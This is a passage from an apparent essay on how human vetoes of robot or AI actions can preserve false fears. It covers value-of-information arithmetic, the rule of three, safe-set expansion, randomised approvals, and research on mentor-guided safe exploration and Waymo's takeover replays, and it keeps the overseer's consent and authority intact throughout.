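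Saunders and colleagues suggest having people explain what makes an action catastrophic, so that the Blocker can learn from fewer examples. Explanations would also help with false fears. If A had labelled the blocks "loose bracket", somebody could find and review them after a mechanic replaced the bracket.

How an agent responds to being blocked depends partly on its training algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some algorithms ignore changes to the agent's actions, while others adapt to them. If a robot stops proposing fast grasps, that may be a result of its algorithm and provide no new evidence about the shelf.

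### Robots that learn when to intervene

More recent work in robotics automates other parts of the overseer's job. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems in which a person decides when to take over from those in which a learned component decides. AIM, a system of the second kind, learns to approximate the person's own rule for intervening and uses it to request help. If AIM learned a rule based on a false fear, the robot would ask for help too often, but a person would still answer each request and could answer differently after learning more, which the Blocker does not allow.

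A system that learns from interventions also has to work out why people intervene, and it will often be wrong if it assumes they saw danger. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. People tended to take over when the robot had made little recent progress. Its current action was about as good at those moments as when they left it alone, and their corrections fell well short of the best available action. A model in which people respond to stalled progress ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real users did, while a model in which people react to single bad actions did worse. A learner that treated each takeover as a sign of danger would have misread many of them, though these people were helping a robot learn and may have different reasons for safety vetoes.

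In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to predict when its operator would next take over and to avoid those situations. They kept the prediction out of the robot's estimate of long-term reward because it "predicts operator behavior, not task cost". This separation is sensible because it keeps the operator's habits from directly altering the robot's estimate of what an action is worth.

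The prediction still steers the robot, however. If the operator took over because of a false fear, the robot would learn to avoid the situation and would collect less evidence about whether the fear was justified. Takeovers would become less frequent whether or not it was. In the drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training was 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a version without the predictive model. Success rates also rose in all five tasks, to between 85% and 100%, so avoidance doesn't seem to have hurt the robot's performance. But the single operator followed a strict rule, taking over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, so false fears had little chance to appear in the experiment.

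Another danger is that a system that has learned to help a robot will keep helping after the robot no longer needs it. *UniIntervene* (2026) presents a system that detects when a robot is stuck and uses past interventions to guide it towards recovery. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), keeps learning when to help as the robot improves, and reserves periods in which the robot must work without automated help. These periods get longer after repeated successes and shorter if the robot strays too far from a demonstrated path or a person has to step in for safety.

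Across five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 0.77% of training steps under Lin and colleagues' system, compared with 54.03% under an established method that relies on a human operator. The system's average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for the established method. Automated helpers did most of the intervening, and helpers and people together still controlled 56% of the steps. Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without the unassisted periods, so the effect of those periods is unknown.

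The idea addresses the weakness of a permanent Blocker by regularly producing evidence about whether an intervention is still necessary. A warehouse operator could agree to suspend copied blocks for a similar test. The operator's own vetoes couldn't be tested this way, because a robot that ignored them would be disobeying the operator, even if it did so on a schedule.

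## Deciding whether a trial is worth its risk

However, the operator can lift a veto for a single test retrieval. At a hazard estimate of 40%, that retrieval has an expected loss of 78, but a far-sighted operator also counts the value of information, which is the expected gain from the better decisions the result would allow later.

### One trial in the warehouse

Suppose T retrievals from the shelf remain, and the operator approves the first as a trial. With Tong's outcome probabilities, the operator should expect one of three results:

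| Result of the trial | Probability, as the operator sees it | Hazard estimate afterwards | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples or item drops | 36% | 100% | Veto, worth 0 |
| Faster pick | 57% | 0% | Approve, worth 430 each |
| Normal pick, instability later | 7% | 57% | Veto, worth 0 |

Only the faster pick changes what the operator does next. It adds 0.57 × 430, or about 245, to the expected value of every later round, so the trial as a whole is worth

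−78 + 245 × (T − 1)

With one retrieval left, the trial loses 78. With two left it gains 167, and with a hundred left it gains about 24,200. The formula slightly understates the gain, because a second trial can be worth running after an unclear result. At a hazard estimate of 57%, another trial has an expected loss of 296 but adds 175 to each later round, so it is worthwhile if at least two more rounds follow.

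All of these numbers come from the operator's own beliefs, including the mistaken 40%, so the trial makes sense without anyone first convincing the operator that the shelf is sound. An operator who keeps vetoing with a hundred retrievals left is making a mistake by their own standards.

The later rounds must involve the same bracket. If a mechanic will replace the rack on Friday, T counts only the retrievals before Friday. The operator could also find out by inspection. An inspection that always revealed the truth would be worth 258 per round (60% of 430), or 25,800 over a hundred rounds. The operator should therefore choose the inspection over the trial if it costs less than about 1,600.

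### When the harm is larger

Now replace the average harm of 840 with an unknown amount H. The trial itself is worth 258 − 0.4H, and the later rounds are worth the same as before. The trial pays only if H is below these limits:

| Retrievals left, including the trial | Largest harm at which the trial pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 645 |
| 2 | 1,258 |
| 10 | 6,160 |
| 100 | about 61,000 |
| 1,000 | about 613,000 |

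With a hundred retrievals left, vetoing a trial is short-sighted if a bad shelf means a loss of 840 and correct if it means a loss of 100,000, even though the operator holds the same belief in both cases. An inspection would be worth 25,800 in either case because the information is equally valuable, but the larger loss makes a trial too risky a way to get it.

A long enough future can justify any trial if the possible harm has a fixed size, as in the table. But some harms would also end the future rounds in which the trial was supposed to bring its benefit. Suppose the only harm from a bad shelf is that the retrieval closes the warehouse for good, and the warehouse's other work is worth W per round. Each extra round then adds 245 to the benefit of the trial and 0.4W to its expected loss. Over a long period the trial is worthwhile only if W is below about 613, and a longer future doesn't help.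 If the operator believes no benefit could outweigh a collapse that could kill a colleague, no number of rounds is enough.

A false belief also distorts this calculation. Suppose H is 100,000 and a hundred retrievals remain. For an operator who believes the hazard is 40%, the trial has an expected loss of about 15,500. If the true hazard is 1%, the trial has an expected gain of about 39,500. The frightened operator does the arithmetic correctly and still declines the test that would probably have ended the fear. For harms of this size, self-sealing caution persists even when the operator carefully calculates the value of information, so any correction has to start with evidence that doesn't require running the retrieval.

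### What a clean record shows about rare harm

Suppose a bad bracket behaves like a sound one, except that it brings down the rack once in 1,000 retrievals. One clean trial would then lower the operator's estimate of the chance that the bracket is bad from 40% to 39.98%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 4,200 clean trials.

Drug safety researchers have the same difficulty when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. They use the rule of three: after n independent cases without the harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes it as a regulatory requirement.

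The rule comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if the true rate is r. That chance is about 5% when r is 3/n, and smaller when r is higher, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. Three hundred clean trials therefore put the limit at 1%. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, a warehouse would need about 300,000 clean trials, which would take more than eight years at a hundred a day. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes about 4.6.

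The number of trials needed depends on how bad the harm would be. An action whose worst result is a spilled box doesn't need eight years of testing before approval. With the original payoffs, approval breaks even when about 30% of retrievals cause harm, and nine runs without harm are enough to put the 95% upper limit on the harm rate below that. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

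For severe harms, the rule shows why direct testing can be unacceptable. Establishing a limit of r takes about 3/r trials, so if the true rate is exactly r, the trials will cause three harms on average, however low r is. For example, showing that fatal collapses happen in fewer than one in 100,000 retrievals would take about 300,000 retrievals. If the true rate were right at that limit and each collapse killed one person, the programme would kill three people on average. Testers would presumably stop early, but only after the first death.

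The count is also informative only if people looked for harm and reported what they found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. Finding none is stronger evidence when 99% of a population has answered than when 10% has, but only if people answer truthfully. If pickers don't bother to report small spills, a hundred days without a report are weak evidence of safety.

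Different kinds of cases also need separate counts. If 300 clean runs are split equally among six kinds of rack, each kind has had only 50, so its limit is about 6%. Repeating the retrieval 300 times on one sound rack would provide almost no evidence about the others.

Some harms happen even when the action being tested isn't taken. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the painkiller, so they added a comparison group. A trial in a warehouse where stacks sometimes topple on their own would need one too.

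Finally, 3/n is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean runs the true risk may be far below 1%, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. An overseer who treats the limit as the actual risk will veto too many trials.

### Approving freely at first and strictly later

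An overseer who runs trials must also decide when to stop. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a simple case. Applicants, for loans for example, arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker can't tell them apart. Accepting an applicant is worth 1 − c if the applicant succeeds and −c if the applicant fails. A rejection is worth 0 and reveals nothing. The decision-maker discounts future payoffs at a constant rate.

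The best policy accepts as long as the estimated success rate is above a threshold. As in the one-armed bandits of Berry and Fristedt, once the policy rejects, it never accepts again. Wei adds to this by showing that the threshold starts below the break-even rate, c, and rises towards it as results accumulate.

The earlier example, with payoffs of +1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, shows why. An overseer who started out neutral would estimate a success rate of one third after seeing one failure, and also after seeing 99 successes and 199 failures. After one failure, the overseer should approve again, since a few good results could still raise the estimate above one half and lead to a long run of gains. After 99 successes and 199 failures, the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter, and another approval would lose a third of a point on average.

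A reviewer can check whether an overseer bans an action after one bad result but would tolerate the same failure rate in a longer record, which is the reverse of this policy. A follow-up paper, *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021), extends the approach to several types of applicants, each with its own threshold. Similarly, a warehouse could be strict about a kind of rack it knows well while still testing a new one.

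The answer changes if the decision-maker cares only about the average reward over an unlimited future. Wei proves that the best policies then have a positive probability of accepting, whatever the evidence so far. That probability depends only on the evidence, which doesn't change during a run of rejections, so the decision-maker is certain to accept again eventually.

Wei's result is a reasonable argument for countering self-sealing caution by retrying actions whose harms are small and recoverable. It doesn't cover a harm that stops the applicants from coming, because the worst outcome in any round of the model is a loss of c, which is less than 1, and the next applicant then arrives as usual. The result also concerns an average over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to any finite number of losses. A policy that wrecked a thousand racks before settling down would score as well as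 one that wrecked none.

### Worlds with traps

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies worlds in which some mistakes are permanent. It starts from asymptotic optimality, a standard that many learning algorithms aim for. An agent meets this standard if, in any world that a computer could simulate, it eventually does about as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. The standard is lenient because an agent stuck in a trap still meets it if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

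Even so, they prove that any agent that meets it is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction, which for a capable agent in the real world would be a severe loss of ability. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true world leads to near-perfect rewards forever.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying every action. Suppose it gave up on some action after ten attempts. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but where the eleventh attempt brings perfect rewards forever. The agent is required to do well in that world too, so it must make the eleventh attempt, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth. If each attempt at a dangerous action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving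 1,000 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

For oversight, this means that a system relying on trial and error is guaranteed to eventually correct every mistaken veto only if it also retries the actions that overseers were right to veto, so some false fears will have to go untested. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

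They also give an example of a sensible agent that stops exploring. It can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a doubtful one that gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially sees an even chance that this time will ever come, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the doubtful action at the start raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and further attempts aren't worth the lost reward. If the action would have started giving rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out and forgoes half of the available reward. Cohen and colleagues rightly consider this behaviour reasonable in a dangerous world, but it leaves the agent with a false belief about the action.

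The theorem is bleak partly because its agents rule out no simulable world in advance, whereas people can rule out many. A mechanic who understands how brackets fail doesn't need to test whether the eleventh collapse will bring some enormous benefit. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying only on trial and error for evidence, but a weaker one against an occasional trial by someone who knows the equipment.

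### Staying close to what is familiar

A learner with no one to ask can still refuse to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) models an agent that already has a way of doing its task and chooses in each round whether to use it or abstain. Like a veto, abstaining gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on how much the agent can lose.

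Two assumptions make the problem tractable. Acting has a positive payoff in the most familiar situation, and the payoff changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. Acting in a situation close to a safe one therefore can't be disastrous.

Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts in the first round, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. They also show that caution isn't always enough. Suppose all T situations the agent will meet lie at a distance of T from the familiar one. Acting there might gain 1 every time, or it might lose about L × T on the first attempt, and the agent can't tell which without acting. If both are equally likely, never acting forgoes T/2 on average, and acting even once risks a loss of a similar order, so no method does well in both cases. This is the same calculation as in the warehouse example with large H,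 with a harm that grows as fast as the benefit.

The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation and divides it into small boxes. The agent acts in each box until the results show with high confidence that acting there is harmful. It always abstains outside the region. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is about 9 for ten thousand rounds and 14 for a million. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round relative to the best possible choices shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. It shrinks very slowly if many features are needed to describe a situation.

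Inside the boundary, the agent has to collect evidence before it gives up on any action, so a groundless fear doesn't last. But outside the boundary it abstains without any evidence, so an action that would have earned a reward of 1 every time stays untried. Liaw and Plaut call the resulting loss "the price of caution". Their guarantee holds because situations outside the boundary are rare when the radius is large enough, which is little help if a warehouse keeps its most valuable goods on its one unusual rack.

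### Asking someone who knows better

Most theoretical work on permanent mistakes gives the learner a mentor, who can show what they would do in a given situation. In the simplest version of the problem, one of two doors leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The learner can only guess which door is better unless a mentor who knows shows it which one to choose.

Cohen and colleagues follow their discouraging theorem with an agent of this kind, called Mentee. It lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise does whatever it currently believes is best. They prove that Mentee hands over control less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor, assuming that its initial beliefs give some weight to the true world and to the mentor's actual way of acting. In a simulated grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where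 the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and outperformed both its mentor and three agents that explored on their own. Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is, but Mentee could still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success only by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. They first show that, in general, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor, because it keeps meeting situations it learned nothing about from its earlier questions.

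Their second result adds two assumptions. An action the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then follows its best prediction of the mentor. It asks the mentor at random times and whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the predicted action. As the number of rounds grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero. In practice, the agent may still ask often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives roughly 100,000 questions in a million rounds with one feature per situation, and about 720,000 with ten.

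Under this measure, a needless veto doesn't count as an error. An operator who never lets anyone touch the shelf has a perfect safety record, and so does an agent that copies the operator. The agent also never observes how safe its actions were, so it learns about safety only from the mentor.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) brings rewards back in. The agent now has to earn nearly as much as the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, in a setting with permanent mistakes, no resets and infinitely many situations. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that the average shortfall per round goes to zero while the agent asks for help less and less often. This is an impressive result, and Plaut and colleagues believe it is the first such guarantee for a setting so general. A needless veto now lowers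 the agent's reward, but it lowers the mentor's by exactly the same amount, so it doesn't add to the shortfall.

### When the mentor is wrong

Suppose the operator in the sound shelf example vetoes every fast grasp for a hundred rounds. A robot that learns to leave the shelf alone has a shortfall of zero compared with the operator, so the guarantee holds. But the mistake remains, and the robot has a shortfall of 43,000 compared with someone who knows that the bracket is sound.

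These papers are explicit about their choice of benchmark. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who isn't optimal, and the 2024 paper argues that high-stakes applications should have one who is almost always safe. An overcautious operator easily meets that standard. The theorems allow the agent to do better than its mentor, as Mentee did in the grid, but they don't guarantee it. Where an overseer can veto the agent's own proposals, a better idea would be proposed but not tried.

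*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that deliberately leaves new things to its mentors. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but could reduce them to −L. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected score falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of being stuck at −L from now on is enough to trigger this. Mentors also take over at random times to show the agent what they know. The chance of such a period starting falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

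Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own decisions will never bring about a given kind of event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each additional bit needed to describe the event, so the protection is strongest for events with simple descriptions. The agent as defined can't be run on a real computer, and nobody has yet tested an approximation.

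If "a fast grasp from the top shelf" is simple enough to describe, this theorem covers it too. An agent whose mentors have always refused the grasp will never be the first to choose it, whether the shelf is rotten or sound. A false fear might survive with the mentors of Plaut and colleagues, but here the safety guarantee ensures that it does. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't take some harmless actions because it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. They suggest that more adventurous mentors might help if someone could verify that those mentors were safe. Since the agent's benchmark is its best mentor, one operator without the false fear could be enough.

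As Plaut and colleagues describe it, Kosoy (2019) proved that an agent can approach the best possible reward, and not just the mentor's, if a single mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. The proof assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses about the world. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a situation only after seeing the mentor take it there. An operator who approved the fast grasp once in a hundred requests, perhaps when the aisle was empty, would eventually give the agent the example it needs. If the operator never approved it, the agent would never try it either, however long the two worked together.

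## Collecting evidence with the overseer's consent

An operator who refuses the fast grasp may still agree to other ways of learning about it. Some put nobody at risk because they use existing records or simulations. Others involve trying a slower grasp or a lighter load, and eventually a few trials of the fast grasp itself. It makes sense to start with the safest, since the result may settle the question or show that the next step is too dangerous.

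### Records from other sites

Another warehouse may already have made the same grasp thousands of times from the same model of rack. Its records contain real outcomes at full speed and full weight, but they are misleading if the two sites differ. For example, the other warehouse may allow fast grasps because its brackets are new, in which case its clean record is weak evidence about old brackets.

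The hard part is finding a comparable site. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) propose a method for mobile phone antennas, where testing one new setting can take a day and a bad one can leave users without coverage. Before anyone adjusts a new antenna's tilt, the method uses existing results to compare how it and other antennas respond to changes in beam width. It then borrows ten data points on tilt from the antenna with the most similar response. A warehouse could likewise compare sites by how much their racks sway during slow retrievals, which every operator approves, and then borrow the fast-grasp records of the closest match.

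The method assumes that antennas that respond alike to one setting will respond alike to another. This was true in the simulated network that Castell Blasco and Bouton used, but they note that the benefit may shrink if the best match is poor. For an overseer, a poor match could be worse than no match because it could make a dangerous action look safe.

### Simulation

In a simulator, the robot can make the vetoed grasp repeatedly, and the operator can see how hard it pulls on the shelf and whether the item slips. But the operator can't learn from the simulator whether this bracket is sound, because somebody has to enter the bracket's strength first. If the operator and an engineer disagree about the strength, each can enter their own estimate and get the result they expect. Simulation is more useful for estimating the load that the bracket has to hold. If the simulated grasp never puts more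 than 300 newtons on the bracket, a mechanic can load the real one to 600 newtons without using the robot.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines simulation with real trials. Its system, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it can always fall back on. This policy can come from a simulator. On the real machine, SOOPER tries something new only if the safety penalties so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of those from trying it and then falling back, stay within a set limit. Each real run improves a learned model of the machine, which SOOPER uses to train bolder behaviour. In one test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it ended up with about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout.

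The guarantee requires a known bound on how much the simulator can differ from reality, and a fallback policy that is safe anywhere within that bound. If the simulator leaves out rust, the bound may be wrong, and simulated runs won't expose the error. The budget also limits the average harm per run without ruling out any particular accident, which is adequate for scraped bumpers but not for falling racks.

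### Replaying what a takeover prevented

A simulation can go wrong in fewer ways if it only fills in the last few seconds of a real event. Companies that test self-driving cars have many such events, because when a safety driver takes over, no one sees how the automated run would have ended. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how one such company, Waymo, reconstructed the missing endings. The paper covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained safety driver at the wheel.

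The replay starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. The researchers feed the recorded sensor data to the car's software and calculate where the car would have gone. They then compare this path with the recorded paths of other road users. They count no contact if the paths never overlap. Otherwise, they replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved, and check again. If the two still collide, they use the speed and angle of impact to estimate how severe the collision would have been.

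The model of other people's reactions is necessary because a takeover changes what they do. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never needs to brake. If the replay kept that vehicle on its recorded path, it would show the vehicle hitting the slowing car, although its driver would probably have braked.

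Schwall and colleagues also used the software version running on the day of each takeover. Later versions incorporated lessons from these same takeovers, so their results could have been misleading.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact when replayed in simulation. The replay ended in contact in 29 cases, and another 18 contacts happened on the road. None of these 47 contacts would have been likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In four of the simulated cases, another vehicle tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right.

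Waymo counts every switch out of automated driving, and only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show that safety drivers are far too cautious. To measure needless caution, the researchers would have to report how many of the safety-related takeovers prevented nothing.

Individual replays are also uncertain. The model always reacts the same way to a given situation, but a real driver might have been looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues warn that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events that were harmless in simulation might have been crashes. In one case, they assumed that the driver of a car going the wrong way at night was too impaired or tired to react, and in the replay that car hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 miles per hour.

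The replays also can't show how often severe crashes would occur. By the rule of three, a record of none in 6.1 million miles is compatible with one every two million miles, and Schwall and colleagues agree that the mileage is too small to draw conclusions about such crashes. Waymo also judged its own cars with its own models. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, describe one check on this, testing the simulator's assumptions on a closed course. They consider neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone.

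An operator who grabs a robot's arm halfway through a grasp leaves a similar record, and an engineer could replay the rest of the grasp. If the operator vetoes the grasp before it starts, there is nothing to replay, and the condition of the bracket would still be unknown.

### Widening the set of safe actions

A milder version of a vetoed action produces real evidence at lower risk. The robot can move slowly, lift an empty box or work above a net, and a coding agent can run a disputed command on a copy of the files. Such tests mislead if the danger appears only at full scale. For example, lifting an empty box may not reveal a crack that lifting a full one would.

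Safe-set expansion turns milder tests into a systematic procedure. An action belongs to the safe set if current evidence gives high confidence that it meets a safety limit. The set starts with actions the operator already accepts. After each test, the learner works out which untested actions are similar enough to be safe too, tests one of them with the operator's approval, and updates the set. The learner repeats this until no further action qualifies.

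The procedure depends on a limit, L, on how fast the danger can change between neighbouring actions. An untested action joins the safe set if

highest plausible danger of a tested action + L × distance between the two ≤ safety limit

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent rule that a safety score must stay above a threshold.

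Suppose the shelf may sway by up to 10 mm, and a measurement of the sway can be off by 1 mm. The operator accepts grasps at 1.0 metres per second and vetoes them at 2.0. The speed changes in steps of 0.1, and an engineer is confident that one step adds at most 1 mm of sway. In fact, the sway is 4 mm at the starting speed and grows by 0.4 mm per step. If the readings happen to be exact, the tests go as follows:

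| Speed tested (m/s) | Highest plausible sway | Room left below 10 mm | Fastest speed now allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 mm | 5.0 mm | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 mm | 3.0 mm | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 8.2 mm | 1.8 mm | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 8.6 mm | 1.4 mm | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 9.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 2.1 |
| 2.1 | 9.4 mm | 0.6 mm | 2.1 |

The disputed speed of 2.0 qualifies after four tests, none of which could have exceeded the limit if the engineer is right. The expansion stops at 2.1, although every speed up to 2.5 is safe. Repeated measurements would narrow the 1 mm margin, but even perfect measurements would let the operator reach only 2.3.

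Suppose the operator fears that one step could add 7 mm. After the first test, the highest plausible sway at 1.1 is 5 + 7 = 12 mm, so that speed doesn't qualify and the expansion stops at once. Measuring again at 1.0 won't help, because even an exact reading of 4 mm leaves only 6 mm of room, less than the 7 mm the operator fears. The operator's false belief about the rate of change blocks the test that would most directly correct it.

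One option is to take measurements at slower speeds, which the operator already accepts. Readings of 3.2 mm at 0.8 and 3.6 mm at 0.9 would suggest that each increase in speed adds very little, though they couldn't rule out a sudden jump above 1.0. If there is one, a limit that is too optimistic is much more dangerous than one that is too pessimistic, because the second test goes straight to 1.5. The procedure also needs a warning sign that grows before any harm occurs, which a bracket that holds steady until it snaps doesn't provide.

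Baumann and colleagues tested their method, CoLSafe, on a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe caused no failures in simulation or on the real arm. In simulation, the set of actions it classified as safe had stopped growing by the 60th trial, whereas the set for an established method, SafeOpt, kept growing and was larger after 400 trials. SafeOpt needed about an hour of computation to choose its last test, compared with 12 seconds for CoLSafe. The comparison depends on the settings of both methods, but it shows that a more conservative calculation can leave safe actions permanently untried.

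### Safe actions beyond a gap

Suppose the robot can reach an item safely from the left or the right of a pillar but would hit the pillar from any angle in between. An operator who starts on the left and allows only small changes of angle at a time will correctly stop before the pillar, and will never learn that the right side is safe.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, describe the same obstacle for whole policies. Their learner follows only plans that would keep the machine safe, and return it to a known safe region, under every model that still fits the data. It favours those plans likely to be informative. They prove that, with high probability, the learner finds out how the machine behaves to a chosen accuracy in finite time without breaking a safety limit, and they demonstrate the method on car racing and drone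 navigation. However, their guarantee covers only safe policies connected to the starting set by an unbroken path of other safe policies. To discover any others, the learner would have to run policies that might be unsafe.

Evidence from elsewhere can remove this limit, but more patience or better measurements can't. In an example from Castell Blasco and Bouton, borrowed results identified three separate safe regions for a new antenna. They warn that without such evidence, a poorly chosen starting set and conservative settings can keep the search permanently in the region where it began. In the warehouse, a floor plan or records from a site with the same pillar could justify approving the approach from the right without testing the angles in between.

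### Approving a random few

If many similar requests come in, the operator can agree in advance to approve a small random share of those they would otherwise veto. The operator first excludes any request that could lead to serious harm, then marks the borderline cases among the rest.

The strict operator vetoed 400 of 1,000 requests. If 200 of those were borderline with little at stake, a 10% draw would approve 20 of them. If 2 of the 20 caused harm, the operator could estimate that about 20 of the 200 would have. Even if the operator put the hazard at 40% in every case, the 20 approvals would have an expected loss of only 20 × 78 = 1,560.

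The draw has to be random because an operator who chose the 20 would probably choose the safest-looking ones, and a robot that gains from approvals might do the same. The operator can still refuse any drawn request, but the log should include those refusals because they make the remaining sample less representative. The draw provides no evidence about the 200 vetoes outside it. Even 20 clean runs would be compatible with a harm rate of 14%, which may be acceptable for spilled boxes but not for anything worse. The veto remains binding because the operator sets the terms of the arrangement and can end it at any time.

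*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) compared random approval with other policies on ten public datasets, covering subjects such as credit, marketing and reoffending. A program trained on 5% of the cases, then decided on the rest as they arrived and received the outcome only for those it approved. The penalty for each wrong decision was the distance between the case's expected value and the approval cutoff, so mistakes on cases near the cutoff carried small penalties.

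A greedy version of the program approved a case only if its best estimate was above the cutoff. Another version also approved some cases at random, less and less often as time went on. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose approves any case that could plausibly be above the cutoff, given how little the program knows about similar cases. These are some of the total losses when half of the cases were below the cutoff:

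| Dataset and type of model | Greedy | Some random approvals | Approval when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn, linear | 47.0 | 30.7 | 14.9 |
| Bank marketing, linear | 164.2 | 117.9 | 74.6 |
| German credit, linear | 14.7 | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Diabetes, linear | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Bank marketing, logistic | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Across the 40 main comparisons, random approval beat the greedy program in 30, often by less than 1%. Approval under uncertainty beat the greedy program in 37, but some of those gains were also close to zero.

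Jiang and colleagues also prove that the greedy program can get stuck in the same way as a myopic overseer. In their example, a tenth of the cases have nothing in common with the others and are only just worth approving. When the true value of these cases is one standard error above the cutoff, the program permanently stops approving them about 16% of the time.

The experiments probably make the exploring methods look better than they are, because Jiang and colleagues tuned how much each one explored to get its best result. They also cite an earlier study of spam filtering in which random approval did worse than a greedy strategy. Nothing in these datasets could do lasting damage. Approval under uncertainty favours the least familiar cases, so an overseer should use it only after removing every case that could have a serious outcome.

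### Agreeing when to stop

If the operator is still unsure and thinks a full trial is worth the risk, the two sides need a written plan before the first run. It should state the maximum number of runs, the result that ends the trial, and who can stop it early. Without this plan, a supporter of the grasp could keep adding runs until the record looked good.

But a strict stopping rule can bring back the original problem. Suppose the operator agrees to fast grasps from nine randomly chosen racks, and the trial fails at the first harm. If the true harm rate is 30%, the break-even point, the grasp has only a 4% chance of passing. But if the true rate is 10%, which makes the grasp well worth approving, it still fails 61% of the time.

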